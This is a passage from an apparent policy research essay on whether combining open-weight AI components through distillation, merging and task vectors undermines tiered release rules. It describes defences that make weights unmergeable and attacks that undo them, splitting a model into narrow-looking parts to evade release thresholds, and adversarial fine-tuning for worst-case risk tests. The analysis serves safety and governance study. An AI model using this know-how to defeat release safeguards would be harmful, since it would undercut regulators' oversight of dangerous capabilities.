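where L<sub>t</sub> measures the mismatch with teacher t and λ<sub>t</sub> sets that teacher's influence. For the lists that describe parts of a picture, the mismatch is the average squared difference. The developers also have to put the teachers on a common scale. DINOv3's summaries of whole pictures vary much more than SigLIP2's, so without an adjustment the student would mostly learn to copy DINOv3.

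| Test | SigLIP2 | DINOv3 | SAM3 | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a picture | 84.8 | – | – | 83.1 |
| Labelling every region | 42.7 | 55.9 | – | 55.2 |
| Matching points between pictures | 42.6 | 58.7 | – | 60.6 |
| Outlining objects named in text | – | – | 54.1 | 44.7 |

The student has 631 million weights, less than a tenth of DINOv3's 6.7 billion. It nearly matches SigLIP2 and DINOv3 at what each does best, but falls well short of SAM3. Earlier RADIO encoders are already part of larger systems, including NVIDIA's vision-language model Nemotron Nano V2 VL. An assembler can therefore distil several encoders into one and then connect the result to a language model.

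RADIO's teachers are fixed when training begins. *GRAFT* (2026) describes a way to add teachers later, which would let an assembler extend an encoder as other publishers release their own.

### What distillation requires

Training the specialists usually takes more compute than distilling them. Ma and colleagues used 150,000 to 175,000 answers to train each specialist by reinforcement learning. The student's performance then levelled off after about 25,000 answers in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering. Scoring added almost no time, because a model can process an answer much faster than it can generate one. Someone who downloads finished specialists doesn't have to train them, and EU guidance leaves the teachers' training compute out of the student's total. But that person still needs enough hardware to run every teacher. Gao and colleagues designed their whole process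 for one machine with eight graphics processors, whereas DeepSeek built a special system to load its very large teachers as needed.

The assembler also needs prompts from every field the student should learn or retain. Wang and colleagues found that students trained on narrow sets of maths prompts reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on similar problems, but on harder competition problems they scored 2% to 16% below the model they had started from. A stronger teacher reduced this loss but did not remove it. With the stronger teacher and 10% of the prompts taken from a broader collection, the student beat its starting model on all five tests.

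Prompts for two separate skills may not teach the student to use them together. In the same study, Wang and colleagues distilled one teacher for code and another for long documents. The student improved at both, but its score on questions about large codebases stayed at 44, while the two teachers scored 50 and 58.

The student can learn from an earlier copy of itself in fields that no specialist covers. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that NVIDIA did this for Nemotron 3 Ultra to limit forgetting. Xiaomi also used the student as its own teacher for general knowledge.

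Finally, the student has to be capable enough to learn from its teachers. Gao and colleagues first tried a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but even after training on worked maths solutions, it reached the length limit before finishing 69% to 80% of its answers. Their 3-billion-parameter model's average score across six tests rose from 7.1 to 25.7 after ordinary fine-tuning on all three fields, then to 31.2 after distillation from the specialists, so most of the gain came before distillation.

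### Were the teachers narrow?

A rule requiring general models to stay closed would probably have applied to most of these language specialists too. DeepSeek fine-tuned all its V3.2 specialists from one broadly pretrained base. If it did the same for V4, each of the larger model's teachers started as a model with 1.6 trillion weights, already trained on 33 trillion tokens. With 49 billion weights active per token, the usual rule of thumb puts the compute used before any specialist training at about 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, just under the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold in Anthropic's framework.

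Specialist training often made these models better in other fields. Xiaomi reports that reinforcement learning on software tasks also improved its model's maths and general reasoning. Chang and colleagues tested each of their five specialists in the other four fields, and the specialist beat the base model in 17 of the 20 cases. Some exceptions were large. The science and maths specialist scored 15.9 at finding items on a computer screen, down from the base model's 51.3, but it remained good at answering questions about pictures and reading documents.

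The students were also general from the start. Xiaomi's model scored 84.7 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, before distillation and 84.9 afterwards. The specialists improved the students in particular fields, but there is little sign that they made them general.

A direct test would use teachers that fail outside their own fields and a student with little general ability. RADIO comes closest, but its student is only an encoder. A specialist like AlphaFold could not score a student's text, because it outputs protein structures, not word probabilities. An assembler would have to turn AlphaFold's predictions into written examples, and would still need a language model able to learn from them.

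## Does combining parts create general ability or only add skills?

A student with ten specialist teachers may still be only a collection of ten skills. How far a combined model is more than that depends on which of three outcomes the combination achieves:

- Retention: the combined model keeps the skills of its parts.
- Composition: it solves problems that need skills from two parts at once.
- Generalisation: it improves on tasks that nobody trained any of the parts to do.

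There is good evidence for retention, fairly good evidence for composition, and only weak evidence for generalisation.

### What would show each outcome

Testing retention only requires running the combined model on each part's own tasks. Composition needs a stricter comparison, because a system that sends each question to the right part can score well without joining any skills. If S(A) is the set of test problems that model A solves, a perfect router solves S(A) ∪ S(B), so composition is clear when

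|S(A ⊕ B)| > |S(A) ∪ S(B)|.

Suppose A solves 30 problems out of 100, B solves 20, and 10 of those are the same. Together they solve 40 different problems, so the combined model has to solve more than 40 to show more than added skills. If a paper reports only the totals, the overlap is unknown, and the safe threshold is their sum, 50.

The combined maths and code adapters that Prabhakar and colleagues tested probably met this standard. *Tensorized Clustered LoRA Merging for Multi-Task Interference* (2025) reports a similar test with a less clear result. The maths adapter alone solved 11.8% of the problems, the code adapter alone solved 8.0%, and the best merge solved 15.7%, which is less than the sum of the two separate scores.

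A test of generalisation needs to use unfamiliar tasks. It also needs to compare the combined model with both the base model and each part alone, since one part may already do better than the base model on those tasks.

### Skills that work together

The best-known evidence for composition comes from *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024), in which researchers at Sakana AI merged a Japanese language model with two English maths models, all descended from Mistral 7B. Two settings for each parent controlled how many of its weight changes to keep and how strongly to add them. An evolutionary search generated sets of these six numbers, scored each merged model on 1,069 maths problems in Japanese, and generated new sets close to the best ones. After 1,000 trials, the researchers kept the best model. In a second search, they interleaved its layers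 with those of the Japanese parent to make a larger model.

The final test had 250 other problems. An answer counted only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese, so the test required both skills.

| Model | Maths in Japanese | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, the shared base | 2.0 | 55.7 |
| Japanese parent | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| First maths parent | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Second maths parent | 30.0 | 56.5 |
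| Merged model | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Merged model with extra layers | 55.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.4 | – |
| GPT-4 | 78.8 | – |

The parents' scores add up to 58.0, so the totals alone do not prove composition. But Akiba and colleagues also compared the models problem by problem and found that the merged models solved some problems that all three parents had failed. Fine-tuning any one parent on the same 1,069 problems gave a score of at most 43.2. The search mattered a great deal. Merging the same parents with standard settings scored 35.2 with one method and 4.4 with another.

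About half of the improvement on the general Japanese benchmark comes from a maths test, one of the benchmark's nine parts, so the overall gain is weaker evidence of generalisation than it first appears. GPT-4, a closed general model, still performed much better.

In *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day*, Pipatanakul, Taveekitworachai and colleagues (2025) did something similar with two 70-billion-parameter models from the Llama 3.1 family, merging a Thai model with a DeepSeek reasoning model. On 500 maths problems translated into Thai, the parent models scored 60.9 and 78.7, and the merged model scored 83.5. The merged model wrote acceptable Thai in 96% of its responses to general requests, compared with only 19% for the DeepSeek parent.

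This gain depended on fine-tuning as well as merging. The team first fine-tuned the Thai model on reasoning examples, some of them in Thai, at a computing cost of about $120. Without that step, the merged model scored 67.9 on the Thai maths problems, below the DeepSeek parent. Even with fine-tuning, the merged model did slightly worse than that parent on coding problems.

### Reasoning as a difference in weights

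A task vector can also carry reasoning from one model to another, by adding the change that reasoning training made to one model's weights to the weights of the other. In *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*, Horoi, Cho and colleagues (2025) took this change from Nemotron-Nano, which NVIDIA built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and added it to Tulu 3, which another group had made from the same Llama base. Tulu 3's average on six hard tests, mostly in maths, rose from 29.3 to 63.3 without further training. Nemotron-Nano averaged 69.7, so the transfer closed 84% of the gap. When they matched up the two models' internal parts before the transfer, the score rose to 64.4.

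This is retention, because one part already had the skill. In *Knowledge is Not Enough*, Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026) used a weight difference for composition. They trained one model on documents from a source field, then trained it with reinforcement learning in that field, and isolated the weight changes from the reinforcement learning. They added those changes to a second model, which they had fine-tuned only on documents about other software tools.

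The test required the second model to use those tools from memory. In one example, the model without the added difference remembered a tool's name, but when the tool returned an error, it made up other tools. With the difference added, it handled the error. Adding the difference raised the average success rate by 10.3 points, and success improved even for categories of tools that the reinforcement learning had not covered. The two kinds of training had changed the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, which may be why they interfered so little.

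### Gains on new tasks

*Reasoning Vectors* (Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem, 2025) tested whether a weight difference learned on school maths would help in other subjects. When it was added to two Qwen2.5 models, their scores on a coding test rose from 54.9% to 57.1% and from 76.8% to 79.3%. Each gain is only about four more problems out of 164, from a single run.

The largest gain was on a set of difficult logic and language tasks, where the smaller model rose from 6.7 to 16.9. The starting score is so low that much of this gain may come from answering in the right format. The larger model rose only from 27.3 to 28.2 on the same tasks.

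Larger experiments at Google give better evidence. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) made eight specialist models from PaLM 2, each for one kind of task, such as summarisation or topic classification. They merged up to eight at a time and tested the results on four other kinds of task, including sentence completion. On these, the merged models usually beat the base model. With large instruction-tuned bases and more than six specialists, they also beat a single model trained on all eight kinds of task.

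Merging can improve performance on tasks outside the specialists' training. But the new tasks were still short language exercises, not problems from a new field such as chemistry. The main results also don't compare the merged models with each specialist alone, so a specialist may already have had some of the improvement before the merge.

### The argument from the base model

These experiments suggest an argument that recombination is a limited threat to tiered release:

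1. The successful combinations all started from a broadly pretrained base model.
2. The base supplied most of their generality, and the parts added skills.
3. Recombination therefore threatens tiered release mainly where a general base is already public.

The first premise holds for every experiment described in this section so far. The closest counterexample is *No Need to Talk*, in which Filippova, Katharopoulos and colleagues (2024) trained up to 32 language models from scratch, with no shared base. They first trained very small models to sort web text into segments, then trained a separate larger model on each segment. The small models use the opening of a new text to select which larger model continues it. With 32 models of 335 million weights each, the system predicted text slightly better than a single model with 1.3 billion weights, using roughly the same total training compute.

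Training each of the 32 models took only about a thirty-second of that compute, so a threshold applied to one model at a time could miss the whole system. But only one model handles each text, so the system cannot combine two models' skills in one answer. The models also learned from segments of general web text, so they are much less narrow than a protein model. No experiment described here builds a general model only from narrow ones. That is weak evidence that it is impossible, because developers have little reason to try while they can download a strong base model for free.

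The second premise is harder to test because a base and its fine-tuning contribute different things. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, took the weight changes that instruction tuning had made to Llama 3.0 and added them to the untuned Llama 3.1 8B. The instruction-following score rose from 36.4 to 83.3 and the school maths score from 56.6 to 79.8, but the score on a broad knowledge test fell slightly, from 66.8 to 65.1. The broad knowledge therefore came from the base, as the flat knowledge and reasoning scores in the BAR experiment also suggest. But much of the ability to act on arbitrary requests, which is part of what makes a model general in practice, came from the added changes.

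Lin and colleagues also tested how strong a base model has to be to benefit. They took five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B and fine-tuned each on maths. They then added the weight changes from fine-tuning each checkpoint to the other four. The table shows scores on school maths problems.

| Checkpoint | Before | With the best borrowed difference | Fine-tuned directly | Share of direct gain |
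|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 13.2 | 19.0 | 45.1 | 18% |
| M2 | 19.4 | 26.6 | 50.7 | 23% |
| M3 | 24.4 | 39.8 | 60.4 | 43% |
| M4 | 64.5 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 75% |
| M5 | 65.5 | 77.1 | 75.5 | 116% |

Stronger checkpoints gained a larger share, but M4 and M5 were also close in weights, which makes borrowing easier. Comparing M3 with M4 partly separates the two explanations, because the distance is the same in both directions. Adding M3's difference to M4 raised M4's score from 64.5 to 68.6, while adding M4's difference to M3 lowered M3's score from 24.4 to 22.6. M4 had received extra pretraining on maths and science, so its fine-tuning probably relied on knowledge that M3 lacked.

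Yadav and colleagues found a similar pattern with merging. When they merged eight specialist models with 8 billion weights each, the merged model kept 86% of the specialists' performance if the base model was instruction-tuned, but only 39% if it was not.

The conclusion is reasonable if the worry is that someone will build a general model from narrow ones. But where a general base model is already public, a rule that keeps general models closed has failed at that level of ability. Recombining parts could still push the public model past a higher capability threshold, so the argument is a better defense of a rule based on generality than of one based on capability.

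### Which models are open?

How much recombination matters depends on what people can already download. If only narrow models were open, an assembler could cover all their fields by routing each question to the right model, but would still need a general language model to understand unusual requests or plan a task across fields. Training a general model would take far more compute than any of the combinations described here. Tiered release would work best in this situation, though it would need to stop developers from splitting a general model into parts that look narrow.

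Averaging the weights of several capable open models would usually fail if the models shared no base, but other methods would remain. *ScoutRoute* (2026) examines how to choose among whole models that different developers trained independently. Distillation needs only the models' outputs. *Lightweight Reasoning Transfer via Chain-of-Thought Vector Projection* (2026) proposes learning a reasoning signal from a large model and training a small converter so that a smaller model can use the signal.

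Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, transferred fine-tuning between image-and-text models with different architectures. They recorded how training had changed the match between sample pictures and descriptions, then calculated an edit that would cause the same change in another model. When a model received two tasks from two other models this way, it kept 80% and 74% of the gain it would have had from its own fine-tuning records. This suggests that the models don't need to share a base, but they may still need a general one, since all of them had broad pretraining.

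In late 2026, strong general models with open weights are available to build on. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the leading models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best public closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

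Other measures give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about four months, both on a general capability index and on the length of tasks that models can complete. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's closed models commercially successful.

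An assembler therefore no longer needs recombination to obtain a general model. It is still unclear how much added parts could improve the best open models. The composition experiments described here used models with at most 70 billion weights, and random merges of public fine-tunes have brought only small gains. There is little evidence that recombination alone could close a gap of several months in every field, but a large gain in one field is much more plausible.

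### Modules with abilities that the open base lacks

A combined model can be dangerous without being more general than its base. Horoi and colleagues raised Tulu 3's score on a difficult maths competition from 4.6 to as much as 61.2 by adding a weight difference, so a part can carry an ability that the model receiving it almost entirely lacks. If a future module added a dangerous skill this way, the open base could supply the language, planning and tool use that the module lacked.

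The module might look harmless alone because it cannot complete a project without other components. Suppose a project has ten steps that must all succeed. An open model succeeds 90% of the time at each of nine steps but only 5% of the time at the tenth, so it completes the project about 2% of the time (0.9<sup>9</sup> × 0.05). Adding a narrow module that does only the tenth step, with 90% success, raises this to 35%. A better open model that succeeds 99% of the time at each of the other nine steps would complete the project less than 5% of the time alone, but 82% with the same module.

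In real projects, people can retry failed steps or get help from elsewhere. A module made for a closed base model may not fit an open one. But someone combining the parts might not need to merge them, because an open model that can use software could run the specialist model as a separate program. A rule that allowed the module to be published because it was narrow would not account for this risk, which would grow as open base models improved.

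## Can released weights be made to resist recombination?

A publisher can alter a model's weights before release so that the model works normally alone but fails when someone merges it with another. Researchers call such weights unmergeable. In published tests, these alterations often reduce a merged model's accuracy to the level of guessing. But a June 2026 evaluation undid nearly all the protection from two of the best-known methods, and the methods do little against forms of recombination that don't mix weights.

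### The two aims

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unmerging*, state the aims formally. Suppose θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub> are fine-tuned versions of one base model, g(θ<sub>A</sub>) is the altered version of the first, M is a merging method, and L<sub>A</sub> is the loss on the first model's task. The publisher wants

L<sub>A</sub>(g(θ<sub>A</sub>)) = L<sub>A</sub>(θ<sub>A</sub>), and L<sub>A</sub>(M(g(θ<sub>A</sub>), θ<sub>B</sub>)) ≫ L<sub>A</sub>(M(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)).

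The altered model must do its task as well as before, but merging it must give a much worse result than merging the original. The publisher has to achieve this without knowing θ<sub>B</sub> or M.

A publisher can make a model resist merging without changing its outputs, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. Merging requires the loss to stay low along the straight line between the models' weights. The publisher can prevent this by moving the model to a distant set of weights that gives the same outputs, so that the loss no longer stays low along the line to other fine-tuned versions.

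### Changes that cancel inside one model

Three methods, PaRaMS, MergeLock and MergeBarrier, use a symmetry in the attention block. For each token, the block calculates two lists of numbers, a query and a key. The product of one token's query and another's key determines how much information the first token takes from the second. If Q holds all the queries and K all the keys, these products are the entries of QK<sup>T</sup>, where T means swapping rows and columns.

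The publisher chooses a grid of numbers A that has an inverse, builds A into the query weights, and builds A<sup>−1</sup> into the key weights. The two cancel:

(QA)(A<sup>−1</sup>K<sup>T</sup>) = QK<sup>T</sup>.

Now suppose someone averages this model with a second one that doesn't contain A. The product becomes

¼(Q<sub>1</sub>A + Q<sub>2</sub>)(A<sup>−1</sup>K<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> + K<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup>) = ¼(Q<sub>1</sub>K<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> + Q<sub>1</sub>AK<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup> + Q<sub>2</sub>A<sup>−1</sup>K<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> + Q<sub>2</sub>K<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup>).

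The two middle terms contain only A or only its inverse, so A does not cancel in them. Suppose a model has a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3, whose product is 6. If A is 10, the weights become 20 and 0.3, and their product is still 6. A second model has a query weight of 2.2 and a key weight of 2.9. Averaging the unaltered first model with the second gives a product of 2.1 × 2.95, or about 6.2, but averaging the altered model with the second gives 11.1 × 1.6, or about 17.8.

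The attention block has two more grids, which determine what information passes between tokens, and a second pair of changes can cancel there in the same way. The three methods differ in their choice of A and in how they treat the feed-forward blocks:

- PaRaMS, from Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Disrupting Model Merging*, stretches or shrinks each number in the queries separately. It also reorders the neurons in the feed-forward blocks, which deliberately creates the mismatch that makes models from different bases hard to merge.
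- MergeLock, which Wang and colleagues developed, combines random mixing, reordering and rescaling, but only in the attention blocks. In one test, ordinary fine-tuning had moved the query and key weights an average distance of 0.3 from the base model. PaRaMS increased this to 20.1 and MergeLock to 270.3.
- MergeBarrier, from Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Merge My Model! Safeguarding Open-Source LLMs Against Unauthorized Model Merging*, chooses A to push the merged model far from weights that work. It also replaces the feed-forward weights with the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the same calculation, so the model's outputs change slightly.

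The table gives one result for each method, from its developers' own tests. MergeLock leaves the standalone model's outputs unchanged by design.

| Method | Test | Alone, original | Alone, protected | Merged, original | Merged, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaRaMS | Llama 2, emotions in text | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.6 | 21.4 |
| MergeLock | Small image model, scenes | – | – | 78.1 | 3.8 |
| MergeBarrier | Llama 2 13B, school maths | 58.8 | 57.9 | 62.2 | 0.0 |

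These methods suit full models better than adapters. The cancellation works only if the publisher can change the whole query and key weights, and an adapter file contains only an addition to them. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* tested adapter versions of PaRaMS and MergeLock on a small image model. PaRaMS barely affected the merged model, while MergeLock reduced the adapters' own average accuracy from 88.1% to about 6%.

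### Training an update to work at only one strength

The same paper introduces TRAP², which builds the protection in during fine-tuning and works for both adapters and full models. If W<sub>0</sub> is the base model and ΔW the update that training produces, TRAP² minimises

J(ΔW) = L(W<sub>0</sub> + ΔW) − λ · average of w(s) L(W<sub>0</sub> + sΔW) over different values of s.

The first term favours an update that works at full strength. The minus sign makes the second term favour an update that fails at other strengths. At each step, the training program picks s at random from a range that excludes values close to 1. λ balances the two terms, and w(s) = 1/s strengthens the training signal when s is small, where it would otherwise be weak.

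Averaging triggers the failure because it weakens every update. Averaging N fine-tuned models reduces each update to 1/N of its strength, or an eighth when eight models are merged. TRAP² trains the protected update to fail at strengths like these.

The main experiments used image classifiers. Each merge in the table combined one protected adapter with seven ordinary ones by task arithmetic.

| Model | Base model | Alone, ordinary | Alone, TRAP² | Merged, ordinary | Merged, TRAP² |
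|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 42.5 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 48.3 | 23.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 60.6 | 92.4 | 93.7 | 62.9 | 33.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 54.6 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 49.2 | 14.7 |

TRAP² clearly achieves the first aim. The evidence for the second is weaker than it looks, because the ordinary merges already performed poorly. On ViT-B/32, merging kept only about 13% of the adapters' gain over the base model, and on ConvNeXt the merged model did worse than the base. The effect of protection also depends on the merging method. With CART, protection lowered the ViT-B/32 score only from 49.6% to 41.3%, which is close to the base model's accuracy.

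In a more informative test, on fully fine-tuned models, the best merging method reached 62.4% without TRAP² protection and 38.2% with it. Someone with training data for the tasks could do better. One method that uses such data reached 73.8% without protection and 49.2% with it, so TRAP² removed most but not all of the gain.

TRAP² also damaged the skills of ordinary adapters merged with a protected one. In a small test on Llama 3.1 8B, protected maths adapters worked alone but failed when merged.

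### MergeGuard's uneven results

MergeGuard, described in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025), also alters the model during fine-tuning. It first trains the model with a penalty on large weights, which spreads the model's ability across many small ones. It then cancels some of the most significant changes in the less critical layers. The model still works without those changes when it runs alone, but merging weakens the ones that remain.

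The MergeGuard paper claims that its method lowers the accuracy of merged models by up to 90% and that of the protected model by less than 1.5%. In the best cases, with task arithmetic, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.9% to 11.4%, and a merged Mistral model's score on school maths fell from 75.7% to zero. Across eight image tasks, though, the average fell from 84.5% to 40.3%. On one of them, scene recognition, a model merged with the TIES method still scored 70.8% with protection, compared with 76.5% without.

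The protected model also lost more accuracy than claimed. Its average across the eight tasks fell by about 1.8 points, and its accuracy fell by more than 4 points on both cars and satellite photographs.

### Protection that others can undo

Wei and colleagues tested PaRaMS against a simulated attacker who knew how it worked. Protection had cut the merged model's accuracy from 84.1% to 7.1%, and the attacker restored it to 80.3%. Against a modified version, which lowered the protected model's own accuracy by about 1 point, the attacker restored the merged model's accuracy only to 64.4%. Wang and colleagues presented MergeLock as much harder to undo. In their scene experiment, an attempt to restore the merged models raised accuracy only from 3.8% to 5.4%.

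Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* that MergeLock was no safer than PaRaMS. The table shows merged models' average scores on the protected tasks for a small image model and the language model Qwen2-7B.

| Defence | Image model, protected | After removal | Qwen2-7B, protected | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaRaMS | 5.5 | 66.4 | 3.1 | 48.9 |
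| MergeLock | 5.1 | 66.4 | 2.3 | 49.0 |
| MergeBarrier | 29.3 | 60.8 | 15.8 | 47.1 |
| MergeGuard | 34.0 | 50.6 | – | – |

The unprotected merges scored 67.2 and 49.1, so removing the protections restored almost all the performance lost to PaRaMS and MergeLock. Combining PaRaMS, MergeLock and MergeBarrier in one model did not help much. The image model's score fell to 4.2, but removal brought it back to 60.7.

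Guo and colleagues also propose a stronger defence. It held the image model to 27.4 after the same attack and lowered the standalone models' average accuracy only slightly, from 88.8% to 88.1%. But they designed it to resist this particular attack, and MergeLock's history shows that passing such a test proves little. They did not test TRAP², so the evidence for its robustness comes from its own developers.

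Even the basic protective effect varies between studies. Chen et al. and Guo et al. both tested PaRaMS on ViT-L/14 with the same eight tasks and task arithmetic. Their unprotected merges scored almost the same, but with PaRaMS the averages were 63.4% in Chen et al. and 6.1% in Guo et al. The gap suggests that the two groups applied the method differently. A regulator could not assume that a named method gives a known level of protection.

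### Routes that remain open

An unmergeable model has to give the right outputs when it runs alone, so anyone who can build with those outputs doesn't need to merge its weights. The clearest case is distillation, which trains another model on those outputs. Wei and colleagues expect distillation to defeat any defence that preserves standalone performance. In their test, it brought the merged model to 82.3%, close to the 84.1% reached without protection.

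The same reasoning applies when a system sends each question to the whole model that suits it best, or when a language model runs a specialist as a separate program. A connector reads an encoder's outputs, so it could use a protected encoder as easily as an ordinary one. A router that activates one TRAP² adapter at a time would run each one alone and at full strength, as its publisher intended.

These studies did not test expert modules, where protection is less certain to work. Reordering the neurons inside a feed-forward block does not change what the block computes, so a reordered block should still work beside other blocks. But some assembly methods average the attention weights, and protection should disrupt the averaging.

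The developers of these defences mostly leave such routes aside because they assume a "free-rider" with little money or computing power. Wei and colleagues argue that distillation is pointless because it would take more resources than fine-tuning a new model. That is reasonable for a simple image classifier, but less convincing for a specialist trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, since distilling it usually takes less compute than training it did.

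Most of the tests also used small image models. The language models tested had at most 13 billion weights, far fewer than the specialist models that commercial developers merge or distil. Larger models have the same attention symmetry, but nobody appears to have shown that protection works in them or resists removal.

### Who would choose to use it?

These methods exist mainly to protect property. Li and colleagues, for instance, want to stop people from merging models released under non-commercial licences. The TRAP² paper also mentions safety rules, but it too assumes a publisher who wants to prevent merging.

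A developer who splits a general model to get around a release rule wants the parts to recombine easily, so it would leave the protection out and could even train the parts to merge better. *MergOPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method for making models easier to merge, which improved merges of seven specialists by 3.5% on average and by up to 9.5%. Enneng Yang and Li Shen are named on both this paper and the MergeLock paper.

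If protection were voluntary, publishers acting independently would not all use it. A company showing off a specialist model might want protection, while a hobbyist might be pleased to see others build on an adapter. One protected model is enough to spoil a merge, but an assembler can choose which models to download. If five publishers offer similar chemistry models and four protect theirs, the assembler can use the fifth.

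### What could a regulator gain by requiring it?

A requirement would close that gap for new releases, and would also make them hard to merge with older, unprotected models. Merging is the least demanding form of recombination, so casual assemblers would need more skill, data or computing power. Checking compliance would be fairly easy. A regulator could merge the model with a public fine-tune of the same base, or run a protected update at half strength, which the TRAP² paper suggests as a pre-release test that needs little computing power.

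A developer who wanted the parts to be combined could pass the check and still let others combine them. MergeLock lets authorised users restore the original weights with a secret key, which is the set of grids the publisher used to protect the model. A regulator might like this because it would allow approved merges. But the publisher also knows the key and could leak it, or could quietly publish the original weights under another name.

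Requiring released weights to resist recombination would also block much harmless work. Wei and colleagues count nearly 30,000 merged models on Hugging Face. They leave it to future research to develop a scheme that lets owners choose who may merge their models. Companies that merge their own specialist models before release, as Cohere does, would be unaffected, so the burden would fall mostly on people who build on other people's models.

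The drawbacks might be acceptable for a few components that are risky mainly because they are easy to merge. But approving a component only because it is protected would be a mistake, because the publisher fixes the protection at release and cannot recall the weights, while attackers can keep working on them. The MergeLock paper reported in September 2025 that methods that need few resources could not effectively restore merged models. By June 2026, Guo and colleagues had restored them almost completely.

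## How should a component be judged when others are already public?

If publishers can't reliably stop people from combining released weights, a release rule has to take account of what is already public. One way is to measure how much a new component adds. Let S be the set of public components, and let v(S) be the score of the best system that someone can build from them with modest effort. The marginal contribution of a new component i is

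v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

Measuring a component's marginal contribution suits adapters and encoders, because testing them alone reveals little. An adapter that raises a public base model's score from 45 to 55 has a marginal contribution of 10. Nobody can test every combination of public components, so estimates of v(S), the best score achievable with the components in S, will tend to be too low.

### Why the order of release matters

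Suppose components A and B each score 20 alone but score 60 when combined, and nothing else relevant is public. The rule allows a release only if the best system people could then build scores 50 or less.

| Order of release | First component adds | Second component adds | Component the rule blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 20 | 40 | B |
| B, then A | 20 | 40 | A |

The second component appears to add twice as much as the first, although A and B are equally capable and neither passes 50 without the other. If one developer split a model into A and B, the order hardly matters, because the rule keeps half of the model private either way. The order matters more when the developers are unconnected, because B's developer could lose the chance to publish if A's developer finished a week earlier. Both therefore have a reason to hurry and perhaps to test less.

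The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out credit, removes the effect of order by averaging a component's marginal contribution over every possible order. A adds 20 when it comes first and 40 when it comes second, so its share is 30, as is B's. These shares don't give a regulator a usable rule, even though the split seems fair. Both are below the limit of 50, so applying that limit to each share would allow both components. Lowering the limit to 25 per share would block both, though either one alone would be harmless. The regulator also couldn't calculate A's share before B exists.

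A publisher could also manipulate the shares. Suppose A's developer publishes C, a near copy of A that adds nothing to A but works just as well with B. Averaging over the six possible orders now gives A and C 13.3 each and B 33.3. A's share falls by more than half, even though people can still build the same system.

Release order affects the result under at least one real policy. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's 2025 safety framework, under which a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. If the scenario needed both A and B, the first one released would stay below the threshold and the second would reach it.

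### From added capability to added risk

Policy discussions usually apply the same subtraction to risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the extra risk that open models create compared with closed models or older technology, such as web search. They assess each kind of misuse separately, in six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who might carry it out and with what resources.
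2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier misuse studies against this list and found six incomplete. In their own analysis, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image models can be fine-tuned on a specific person and run on a laptop, and good defences are hard to find.

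Kapoor and colleagues say their framework can't settle release decisions on its own, because it doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits of openness or cover unforeseen risks.

NTIA's 2024 report adopted the idea and counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with widely available weights than without them, greater than the risk from other technology and smaller AI models, and greater than the risk from weights already released. The third condition is close to v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The second fits components badly because NTIA's baseline includes, for example, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Most encoders and adapters are far smaller than that, so they would be treated as part of the baseline instead of being assessed.

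NTIA also warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another. It noted that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so evidence that would justify holding a model back may arrive only after its release.

Researchers have since refined the concept of marginal risk, mainly by testing what a model could do after a hostile actor modified it and by considering which baseline to use.

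### How OpenAI assessed gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss. Developers of open models had often reported only how frequently the published version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues instead tried to make the larger gpt-oss model, with about 120 billion parameters, as dangerous as they could.

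They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of $1 million or more, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. This sets a generous limit on the effort v(S) should allow.

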